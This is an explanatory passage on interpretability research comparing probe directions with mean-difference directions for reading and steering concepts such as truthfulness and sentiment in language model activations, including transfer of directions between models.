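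The writing direction also has a weakness, because it includes everything that varies with the concept. In the book example, u points along "is a book", so steering towards a later date would only make every title look more like a book.

Sadeghi and Becker tested in 2026 which direction works better for changing a model's behaviour. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, they constructed a series of directions

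w_λ ∝ (C_within + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without a concept, and C_within is the covariance of the activations within each group. For a yes-or-no concept, Δμ is the writing direction up to scale. A small λ gives a direction suited to reading, and as λ grows the direction approaches Δμ. The ridge penalty has the same effect on an ordinary probe, so a heavily penalised probe points more nearly along the writing direction.

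They compared these directions for truthfulness and sentiment in instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. So that a direction couldn't score better just by disturbing the model more, they compared steering effects at the same average change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing was. The best probes scored a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for Δμ.

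For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of Δμ. For sentiment, it steered about as well as Δμ, and a direction between the two was 27–56% more effective. That gain shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering. Their prediction held in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept they tested. However, the prediction allowed the two ranges of near-best directions to coincide, so this count is weaker evidence of a difference than it may appear.

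The results support Modell's choice to steer with the directions u rather than with the probe's weights. The evidence is indirect because the experiment tested yes-or-no concepts and single directions, whereas Modell steers along a curve.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. As with a change of coordinates, they passed steering directions through the map from the source model to the target model, and probes through the transpose of the reverse map. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance. Transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. However, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance.

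Steering along a direction that correlates with only one concept can still affect others. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features were mostly sensitive to a single concept, but steering the feature most closely tied to one concept often changed several others.
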